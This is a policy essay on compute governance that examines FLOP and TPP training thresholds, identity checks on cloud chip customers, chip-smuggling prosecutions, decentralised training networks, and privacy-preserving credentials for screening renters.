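Few developers have trained models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts the number of such models at between 50 and 100 in mid-2025, and some developers had made several. A provider that began checks at 10²⁴ FLOP would check more customers than this suggests, because it would count all the compute they rent. If a developer's experiments bring its total to two to four times the compute of its final run, it would reach the threshold with a final run of only 2.5 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Companies that rent chips to run a popular chatbot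 could reach it without training anything.

### Converting between thresholds

Some thresholds count the total FLOP used to train a model. Others use TPP, which measures the hardware regardless of how long it runs. Converting TPP to FLOP therefore requires an assumption about time as well as utilisation:

FLOP = TPP ÷ 16 × 10¹² × utilisation × seconds

Dividing by 16 turns TPP back into trillions of operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, the American limit of 12 million TPP gives:

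12,000,000 ÷ 16 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The table applies the same assumptions to the main thresholds, with rents for B200s. The rents would be two-thirds higher at the lower utilisation of Covenant's participants, about 24 percent.

| Threshold | Where it appears | FLOP in 90 days | H100s needed | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Draft treaty: inspectors must approve the run | 10²² | 4 | $19,000 |
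| 16 H100s | Draft treaty: larger clusters must be registered | 4.9 × 10²² | 16 | $95,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP | EU guidelines: the model may count as general-purpose | 10²³ | 33 | $190,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft treaty: larger runs are banned | 10²⁴ | 325 | $1.9 million |
| 12 million TPP | US remote access rule | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 758 | $4.5 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 3,250 | $19 million |
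| 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked US order; California and New York laws | 10²⁶ | 32,500 | $190 million |

Of the thresholds already in law, only the 12 million TPP limit leads anyone to check who owns a customer. The others impose duties on model developers. For example, California's SB 53 requires developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about safety, and that total includes later fine-tuning.

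President Biden's 2023 order also used 10²⁶ operations, but set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold reflected a worry that a fairly small model could help someone design a pathogen. A compute provider could not easily apply this threshold without inspecting the customer's data.

The EU thresholds are flexible. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, meaning the potential for large-scale harm across the Union, and the European Commission can designate a model trained with less as posing that risk. The 10²³ FLOP figure in the Commission's guidelines is only an indication that a model is general-purpose, and it applies to models that can generate language or turn text into images or video.

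The American limit is lower than its unfamiliar unit makes it appear. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest open-weight models when it came out, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A company with 758 H100s could do that much computation in just under four months. In a year it could reach about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Covenant-72B, the largest known training run over the internet, used 160 B200s, which amount to about 5.8 million TPP. That is less than half the American limit, so the run would have stayed below it even if every chip had been in one data centre and every participant had been Chinese.

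If a law simply counts operations, a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training reaches the threshold in half the time on the same H100s. A threshold set in TPP avoids this problem.

### Registering sixteen chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute believes that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods. Scher and colleagues at the institute drafted a treaty to stop companies from doing so. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could continue training existing models with up to 10²³ FLOP. The researchers chose this separate limit because many strong models are already public, and nobody can prevent people from using them.

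The treaty would also require countries to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and individuals rarely own that many. The researchers wanted a limit high enough that ordinary people would not break the rules by accident, but low enough to make a forbidden training run extremely slow on unregistered hardware.

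At 40 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would take:

- 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP;
- six months to reach 10²³;
- five years to reach 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues give only about a week for the first of these. Finishing that quickly would require slightly more than the chips' top speed on 16-bit numbers, so they probably assumed 8-bit training at about half the top 8-bit speed. On that assumption, the five years would shrink to about two.

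The limit would cover many small operators. Each of Covenant-72B's participants supplied at least eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so each would have had to register. The treaty also treats chips as one cluster if a network combines them for the same job, so it would cover the consumer GPUs that trained Pluralis-8B. It would ban the hospital start-up's planned run of 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP unless the treaty's technical body made an exception, which the draft allows for medical technology.

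*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that they generally use lower thresholds than existing laws. Treaty drafters often want to prevent a model from existing, while most of the laws only require developers to disclose information. A limit of sixteen chips is reasonable for someone who thinks a single mistake could kill everyone, but someone mainly worried about a rival military would get most of the benefit from a much higher limit.

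### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers find better model designs, cleaner data and more effective training methods, so they need less compute each year to match an earlier result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate:

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ 6ᵗ

A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two years from now. The cost of renting the chips would fall from about $190 million to $5.4 million even if chips got no cheaper, and 758 H100s could do the work in three and a half months. A customer could then train a model as capable as those the threshold was meant to cover with less than 3 percent of the compute.

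The answer depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. If it improved only threefold a year, the same result would need 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years. If it improved tenfold a year, the result would need 10²⁴ FLOP.

The calculation also assumes that past progress continues and that improvements help small training runs as much as large ones. It counts only the training run itself, not the experiments that led to the better method. A model that took little compute to train may also have been trained on the outputs of one that took much more, in which case its developer could not have used so little compute without the other model.

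Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that everyone benefits equally from new methods. Covenant AI started training a little over two years after Meta released LLaMA-2-70B. With sixfold annual progress, it should have needed only about 2 × 10²² FLOP to match Meta's model, but it used 4.8 × 10²³, about 20 times as much, and got broadly similar results. Part of the difference may come from training over the internet, and Covenant AI wasn't trying to match LLaMA-2-70B with as little compute as possible. Still, the comparison suggests that developers outside the leading companies may benefit from new methods much later, or only in part.

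A fixed threshold can also become too low over time. As chips become cheaper and ordinary companies train larger models, more harmless customers will cross it. An old capability may also become less dangerous once defences against it improve. Keeping the threshold fixed could therefore mean checking more customers with less reason, while still missing some who pose a risk.

### What Anthropic disclosed

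Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some of these set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this on 4 December. He credits fast algorithmic progress and argues that training compute alone is no longer a good enough guide to what a model can do.

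*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the total includes reinforcement learning and other later training. California counts such training towards its threshold. Most of these Claude models would apparently fall below that threshold.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Kaplan's colleague McCandlish said that a rule based only on 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable models, and that it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the regulations. Anthropic had supported SB 53 with its threshold of 10²⁶ as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently. In that respect, the proposal does not look self-serving.

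But Anthropic (2026) would apply the lower threshold only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This financial test exempts start-ups, which makes sense for a law about publishing safety reports, but it would be a poor test for identity checks on compute customers because a front company may have no revenue.

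The disclosure is also a problem for plans to control AI by monitoring large clusters. The LessWrong post calls it really bad news for most proposed agreements of this kind. It gives the example of Plan A, under which developers would share algorithmic advances publicly while inspectors monitored every cluster big enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters can exploit them too, unmonitored clusters will become dangerous sooner.

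That may be too pessimistic for now. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, so the most powerful could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He guesses that even with the newest methods, a developer would need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match Claude Fable 5.0. A run of that size takes about 32,500 H100s for three months, which is very hard to overlook. However, Anthropic also said that many of its models used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP, without saying how much less.

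### Is compute the right thing to measure?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a government to pick a sensible number. Newer, smaller models regularly outperform older, larger ones. Developers can also improve a finished model with better data, or let it compute for longer before it answers, and training compute reflects little of that improvement. Hooker recommended adjusting the thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

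Later models support her argument. GPT-5 used less compute in its initial training than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by Transformer, but was more capable. A provider that ranked customers by the size of their initial training runs would have ranked a customer training GPT-4.5 above one training GPT-5.

Defenders of compute thresholds usually describe them as only a first filter. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute should identify models that deserve a closer look, with other evidence used to judge how dangerous they are. Officials can measure compute before a model exists, and someone other than the developer can verify it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but note that no one can reliably predict this before training. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues also call compute an indirect proxy in *Toward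 a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), and add that tests of a finished model can miss dangers nobody thought to test for.

This defence works particularly well for identity checks. Before a customer starts, the provider has to decide whether to check them, and the size of the order may be almost all it knows. A harmless company above the threshold has to prove who it is, which is much less serious than a ban on its model. But the defence does not help with dangerous customers below the threshold, because nobody looks at them more closely.

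In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggests that companies compare models by a different measure, pretraining loss, which scores how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A lower score means better predictions. Unlike compute, the score improves when a developer finds a more efficient method. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that an employee of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, called the measure directionally much better than compute alone for this reason.

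Kaplan welcomed the data but objected that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. In his example, reported by IT之家, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the less capable model first.

Whichever side is right about frontier developers, a compute provider can't use pretraining loss to decide whom to check. The loss can't be measured until at least some training has happened, and the provider would need the customer's cooperation to get it. The same is true of most tests of ability. Compute is a crude measure, but it remains the most practical one for a company that rents out chips.

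### Keeping the number up to date

The simplest way to keep a threshold up to date is to let officials change it without passing a new law. The European Commission can already do this for the AI Act. Anthropic recommends that an agency review its proposed criteria at least once a year, and says a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it.

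Reviewing the threshold once a year may be too slow. With sixfold annual progress, the compute needed for a given result falls by about 14 percent every month, so a threshold that was right in January would be six times too high the following January.

Officials also need a way to choose the new threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest running a broad set of tests on new models and lowering the threshold when one matches an earlier model's performance with less compute. For example, if a model needed only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match one that had taken 10²⁶, officials could divide the threshold by five. They would need developers to disclose their training compute, which most companies keep secret for competitive reasons.

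Lowering the threshold every year would eventually bring back the problem of small customers. If regulators started at 10²⁵ FLOP and divided the threshold by six each year to match progress, it would fall to 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP after four years, below the level at which the draft treaty calls for inspectors. At today's prices, a customer could rent that much compute for about $15,000. Regulators would then have to check university laboratories or accept that some customers could train models of that kind unchecked.

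Scher and colleagues want to avoid this choice by slowing algorithmic progress. Their treaty would prohibit some AI research and limit approved training runs to methods on an official list. This might keep a threshold useful for longer, but it would restrict what scientists may study and publish, which is much more intrusive than asking a large customer to disclose its owners.

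## Why are the rules hard to enforce?

A provider can verify its customer correctly and still not know who is using its chips, because the customer may be acting for someone else. Checks on rented chips don't cover smuggled ones, and some training networks have no single company that a regulator could order to run checks. American controls have made advanced chips scarce and expensive in China, but prosecutors describe a smuggling trade worth billions of dollars. The agency that enforces the controls has few inspectors in the countries where much of this trade happens.

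### Customers behind customers

An identity check covers whoever signs the contract, but that company may rent the chips out again, train a model for a client or spend someone else's money. Its documents can all be genuine and still not name the company that is actually using or paying for the chips, which appears only in a second contract that the provider never sees. If there is another company between those two, and each is in a different country, an investigator needs records from several governments to connect them.

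Investigations can be slow, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. According to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*, American officials began investigating the company in 2024 on suspicion of shifting chips to China. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June they inspected the company with Singaporean officials, and Nvidia stopped selling to it.

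The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that ten days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly that the company was still not on the list. He also asked whether Nvidia had known its client. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

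Part of the money came from Alibaba. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* cites June 2024 company records showing that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex, a Singapore company. Apex belongs to a Cayman Islands company whose ultimate parent is Alibaba. A person familiar with the matter said Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance rent for computing capacity in Southeast Asia and took some of their assets as security.

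These reports describe Apex as a customer and creditor, not a shareholder. A compliance officer who looked, as a bank would, for people owning a quarter of Megaspeed's shares could therefore have missed Alibaba. But a customer that pays billions in advance may have a lot of influence over what its supplier buys and whom it serves. A useful check has to cover a company's funding as well as its ownership, and Egan and Heim included unexplained funding in their high-risk profile. In this case the connection was in official registers, and an investment firm betting against Nvidia's shares had pointed it out in May.

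None of this proves smuggling. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Introduced Alibaba to Alleged Chinese Spy Alice Huang* notes that renting computing power differs from illegally exporting chips, and that the reporting does not establish that Alibaba knowingly broke the law. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips. Singaporean police found too little evidence to link Megaspeed's former chief executive to suspected false declarations, although they warned her for giving them inaccurate information.

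The Commerce Department did not need such proof to act. It put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on its trade blacklist because of a "significant risk" that they were diverting chips or would start to, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*.

A listing does not automatically cover a company's subsidiaries. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, that applied the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. The government suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, according to the Federal Register, and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *U.S. Blacklists 32 Firms from China, India Over Security Fears*.

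Megaspeed's 2024 accounts show seven subsidiaries. The November listing names four of them, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. While the ownership rule is suspended, officials have to find and list each company separately, and a corporate group can set up new companies faster than officials can list them.

The White House's accusation against Moonshot AI also involves a supplier that American officials would not normally see. Kratsios alleged in July that Moonshot had acquired some servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) notes that Moonshot had not publicly responded and that China has rejected similar accusations. If Kratsios is right, a supplier in Thailand provided the access. The remote access rule did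 not yet exist, so the supplier had no clear duty to check whether its customer had a Chinese parent.

Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models. Those accounts gave access to models rather than chips, but a cloud company would face much the same problem if one large customer posed as many small ones.

The new rule has already had some effect on customers who use their own names. Moonshot walked away from a $150 million contract for B300 chips in an Indonesian data centre after the rule appeared, according to The Information, cited in The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price in advance, compared with the typical 15 percent, so it evidently wanted the chips badly. The data-centre company knew who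 its customer was and faced a real threat to its own chip supply. A customer who hid behind an intermediary would be much harder to deter this way.

### Smuggled chips

Cloud companies' identity checks do not apply to a chip that someone smuggles abroad and installs in a private data centre. Only the company that sold the chip could have questioned the buyer.

In what prosecutors called the first conviction of its kind, a Texas businessman pleaded guilty in 2025 in a case involving $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. His company had virtually no assets, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), but it received more than $50 million in transfers that prosecutors linked to China. The North Carolina supplier might have stopped the scheme by asking how such a company would pay.

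That would not have been enough in a much larger case, in which prosecutors accuse the seller's own staff. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and to pose as the final user. Many of the servers went on to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in spring 2025.

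The manufacturer's compliance team audited the buyer in August 2025, and a Commerce Department official later did an inspection. Prosecutors say that both saw a warehouse of non-working replicas because the real servers were already gone. If they are right, one of the manufacturer's senior vice-presidents was helping the buyer deceive his own colleagues.

The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (The Indian Express). *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and that the manager, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which denies knowing about the operation and has cut ties with all three men.

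Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, 140,000 chips would cost about $4.3 billion, and the Texas case would account for about 5,000 chips. Smuggling could have been anything from a minor source of China's advanced chips to one of the main ones.

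Newer figures do not narrow it much. Media reports have linked the former Megaspeed chief executive's business network to at least $7.5 billion in sales of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, but American investigators have announced no such finding, according to IBTimes UK. The Commerce and Justice Departments say that under the current administration prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations into alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. If the allegations hold up, those cases set only a lower limit, because they do not include undetected smuggling.

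### What the Chinese price shows

In October 2026, a B300 "rack" that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The $600,000 price suggests the "rack" was an eight-chip server rather than a full rack of 72 chips. If so, the Chinese buyer paid $350,000 per chip, compared with about $75,000 elsewhere.

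The chips sell in China for almost five times their price abroad, which suggests that the controls make them much harder to get without ending the trade. If smuggling were easy, traders would keep buying abroad and selling in China until the price difference barely covered their costs. There would be no Chinese price if the controls worked perfectly, because no chips would be sold there.

The 12 million TPP limit in the remote access rule corresponds to 223 B300s, or 28 servers, which would cost about $17 million abroad and $78 million at the reported Chinese price. At the Chinese price, a start-up might give up or train a smaller model, while a company the size of Alibaba could pay if it had to.

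American controls only partly explain the high price, because Chinese policy also keeps chips scarce. The United States licenses sales of the older H200, yet an eight-chip H200 server cost more than $900,000 in China at the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier. Some 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Chinese manufacturers can't fill the gap. Tom's Hardware puts the supply of Chinese AI chips at up to 3.5 million this year, against demand for well over 5 million.

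A single reported sale also doesn't show how many servers are being sold. One smuggled server can bring in $2.2 million, before costs, to share among everyone who helped, and that profit attracts more smugglers. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's tighter list of approved buyers had pushed more Chinese companies to rent abroad instead of using other routes, including smuggling. If the remote access rule now blocks many of those rentals, some of the demand will probably return to the black market.

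### A run spread over several providers

A developer can split a training run among several providers so that none of them sees all of it. A provider can't discover the rest of the run by watching its own customer more closely, because other companies hold those records.

Splitting training across sites is not suspicious in itself. Moonshot reportedly combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers to train its Kimi K3 model because no single supplier had enough of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google have also trained models across several data centres. A provider that noticed its customer's chips exchanging data with another site would therefore have little reason to report it.

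In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) writes that identity checks are technically straightforward for one provider but difficult to coordinate across providers. The providers would need to share only the customer's verified owner, the amount of compute and the dates.

Suppose a law applies to training runs above a threshold *T*, and providers report every customer who uses more than a smaller amount *F*. To stay out of the reports, a developer would have to involve at least this many providers:

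providers needed = T ÷ F

If the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and reports begin at 10²⁴, a customer would have to split a run across ten places to avoid being reported. Starting reports at 10²³ would raise that number to a hundred, which would make the run slow and awkward to manage. The lower reporting level would also put many more harmless customers on file, since someone who spends about $190,000 on B200s reaches it.

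Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz are not very worried about this. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports their view that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier model, even across many locations. Cloud companies also know which customers rent a lot of computing power, so a government information-sharing programme could catch a developer who splits a training run among them.

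That is a good answer for the largest models and for countries that take part. It is weaker for a training run like Moonshot's, because Chinese cloud companies will not report their customers to the US government. It is also weaker for smaller runs, because developers can choose from many more than a dozen suppliers.

### Who is responsible for a network without an operator?

Most training networks have some kind of centre. Kryś and colleagues distinguish between a central server, which combines the participants' work, and an organisation, which assigns and monitors it. A fully peer-to-peer network, which some developers want to build, would have neither. Its members would coordinate directly and verify each other's work with cryptographic proofs. A regulator who objected to what the network was training would have no obvious person to contact.

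Covenant-72B was far from this. Its participants could be anonymous to the organisers, but each needed eight B200s, which would cost about $36,000 a month to rent at the price Cruz quotes. Few people can spend that much without leaving traceable invoices.

Lidin and colleagues explain that storing all the updates with Cloudflare spared the participants from connecting to each other directly. It also meant that one American company could have interrupted the run. If Cloudflare had closed the accounts, the participants could not have exchanged updates until someone adapted the system to another storage provider.

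The table lists the parties a law could regulate in a training run of this kind. The possible duties are inferred from how the system worked, because no American law imposes them on training networks.

| Who | Role in the run | Possible duty | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that sell or rent out servers | Supply the chips | Identify the buyer or tenant | Each sees only a modest customer |
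| Storage company | Holds the updates | Identify account holders; close accounts if a court orders it | The network can move to another company |
| Whoever runs the validator | Decides which updates count | Admit only identified participants | Others can restart the network from published code |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges | Turn rewards into ordinary money | Identify customers, as many already must | No hold over unpaid volunteers |
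| Software developers | Write and update the system | Build in identity checks | Anyone can copy the code and remove them |

A legal duty on the validator would be the most direct option, because the validator already scores every update and leaves some out. But this duty would end permissionless training as its supporters understand it. Storage companies and exchanges could act without changing the network's design, but a storage company would see only files of numbers and would need someone to tell it which accounts to close.

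A network of gaming cards would be harder for regulators to reach, since its members may already own their hardware. But someone still has to write the software, and many of these developers run ordinary companies, which regulators could reach through their addresses, managers and bank accounts. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that start-ups in decentralised training had raised about $145 million from investors.

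### Tornado Cash and the criminals' landlords

American authorities have already tried to act against software that no one could switch off. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pools cryptocurrency from many users, so outsiders can't easily match deposits with withdrawals. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, saying criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers.

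GitHub, a code-sharing site, immediately took down the project's pages, and Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze money at the listed addresses. But the central programs kept running because the developers had given up their power to change or delete them.

Some users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the government block foreigners' property, but the judges decided that these unchangeable programs were not property because no one could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

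In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Later that month a senior Justice Department official said the department would not approve new charges of the same kind against developers of truly decentralised software that never takes control of users' assets.

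The court's reasoning would protect a training network less. Even if sanctions can't reach the network's published code, that code can't train anything without chips, storage accounts and a validator's server, and each of these belongs to someone who can switch it off. Sastry and colleagues call compute excludable for the same reason.

A conviction like Storm's would be harder to win against a developer whose software combines other people's computing power. American law has long required businesses that transmit money to register, and most states require them to get a licence. Combining computing power carries no such requirement, so a prosecutor would have to show that the developer helped with some other crime. Congress could require network operators to identify participants, but it would then have to decide how much control makes someone an operator.

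Sanctions on hosting companies are a simpler precedent because these companies own or lease servers and have managers whom a government can name. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned the Russian host Zservers for supplying servers to the LockBit ransomware group. In July the US Treasury sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza Group. By November it had also sanctioned a British company that it said Aeza had used to move its infrastructure after the July sanctions.

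So these companies can move, much as a listed chip buyer can set up a new subsidiary. The precedent is also limited, because the governments accused these hosts of supporting cybercrime. Sanctioning a marketplace only for accepting anonymous customers would go much further.

### Few inspectors, long distances

The Bureau of Industry and Security has to enforce its chip rules largely abroad. Grunewald and Fist wrote in 2025 that the bureau had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Thailand alone has more than 60 data centres in operation and about 30 under construction, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast in October that Southeast Asia would host about 75 percent of China's overseas AI computing by the end of 2026.

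More officers would help, but they would still need the host government's cooperation, and the Super Micro case suggests that a visit can give them a false picture. Ansari argues that export controls depend on someone being able to verify where a chip is and who uses it after the sale, but provide no way to do so.

The government therefore relies on sellers for much of the enforcement. The Commerce and Justice Departments say that penalties in export cases have risen 18-fold compared with the previous administration, which gives companies a strong reason to be careful. Nvidia paused shipments of AI servers to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with the new rule, The Thaiger reports, citing the Financial Times.

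The US government had not yet clearly explained how cloud companies should apply for a licence, even though their 90-day period had already begun. A Thai company with no Chinese customers can lose months this way. The local governments have mostly cooperated. Malaysia's trade minister said that companies wanting to stay in the market must follow the American rules, and Thailand promised to act against anyone who re-exports chips.

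The United States can put this much pressure on foreign data centres because their operators want more American chips. An operator that already has enough chips, or buys them from smugglers, has less to lose by refusing to comply.

### Would it mean governing all computing?

Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025) that the whole approach rests on a mistaken view of AI. He sees AI as a collection of applications that grew out of decades of progress in computers, networks, data and software, not as a separate technology that a government can isolate. A government that wanted to control AI as such would therefore have to control the whole digital system, which would heavily burden everyone who uses it.

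Some existing rules cover much more than AI training. India's rule applies to every rented server, whether it trains a model or hosts an ordinary website. The 2024 US proposal began as a measure against hackers, was extended to AI, and would have applied to ordinary web hosting. Even the narrower remote access rule departs from the principle that computing services fall outside export law, and WilmerHale notes that it does not define "remote access".

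Heim and Pilz's point about ownership is the best reply, because a government that cares only about the largest training runs can watch a short list of companies and leave everyone else alone. A limit of 12 million TPP does not cover phones, laptops or web servers. They also argue that frontier training is hard to hide, because it needs either large data centres or smaller ones joined by large fibre-optic connections.

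This reply depends on how much compute the dangerous work requires. Transformer points out that developers may be able to spread reinforcement learning over smaller sites without building new cables. Better algorithms also reduce the need for large sites. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a model that takes 758 H100s three months to train today will, two years from now, need only 21 H100s for the same three months, few enough to fit into three ordinary servers.

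A government that wanted to keep that same model out of the wrong hands would then have to check a large share of the companies that rent AI chips, and Mueller's warning would be close to the truth. If it only wanted to know who was training the most powerful models of the day, it could probably still find out by watching a few very large customers.

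## Can misuse be limited without identifying every user?

Governments can monitor most large AI projects while leaving small customers anonymous. For customers in between, a cryptographic credential could confirm that a person is not under sanctions without revealing their name. Chips that report their location are arriving now, but chips that need regular permission to run are years away. None of these measures would stop someone who adapts an open-weight model on a gaming card. Governments would do better to act on what that person does next, such as ordering DNA or attacking a bank.

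### Checks that rise with the size of the order

A provider could ask small customers for only an email address and a payment, verify the identity of larger ones, and investigate the owners and funding of the largest. For example, the identity check might begin at 10²² FLOP, or about $19,000 of rented B200s, and the full investigation at 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $1.9 million. A student who spends $1,000 on fine-tuning would not have to show a passport, while the hospital start-up would have to name its investors.

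Providers could start limiting misuse almost immediately, since they already keep the usage records they would need. In April 2026, Ansari rated the feasibility of 20 ways to govern AI hardware, judging billing records usable today and KYC checks one step less feasible.

The lowest tier is the weak point. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. In theory, its developers could have hidden the training run by splitting it into 58 runs of 10²² FLOP each. They would have needed 58 accounts and a way to train one model across all of them, which is difficult, although pooled networks openly do something similar. Providers could look for accounts that share a payment source or login address, but the more they compare these records, the less anonymous the lowest tier becomes.

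Tiered checks give the government little new power, because it learns only about customers who spend a lot. But these checks do nothing about small-scale misuse.

### Proving a fact without giving a name

A provider that wants to exclude sanctioned customers needs to know whether each customer is sanctioned, which it can learn without asking for a name. One way is to use a privacy-preserving credential. A trusted issuer, such as a government office or a bank, checks the person once and gives them a digitally signed statement. The person's phone can then produce a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows that a claim is true without revealing anything more.

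Suppose a student in Lisbon wants to rent eight B200s for a weekend. A public office has already checked her passport, compared her name with the sanctions lists and put a signed credential on her phone. The credential contains her name, the date of the sanctions check, and a secret number that never leaves the phone. She and the provider then go through four steps:

1. The provider sends her phone a request. It asks for proof that an issuer it trusts has cleared her in the past month, and includes a random number so that nobody can answer with a copy of an old proof.
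2. The phone shows her what the provider wants to know, and she agrees.
3. The phone calculates a pseudonym and a proof. The proof shows that a trusted issuer signed the credential, that the sanctions check is recent and that the pseudonym comes from the credential's secret number. The phone sends only the pseudonym and the proof.
4. The provider checks the proof with the issuer's public key. If the proof is valid and the pseudonym is new, it opens an account.

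The pseudonym follows a simple rule:

pseudonym = F(secret number, provider's name)

F is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The student always gets the same pseudonym from the same provider, so she can't pose as several customers there. Another provider would see a different pseudonym and couldn't tell that she was the same person.

The scheme could also help detect training runs split among providers. If the phone used the name of the whole scheme in the formula instead of the provider's name, every provider would see the same pseudonym. They could then add up one person's compute without learning who she was. But they could also combine everything else they knew about her, which might be enough to identify her.

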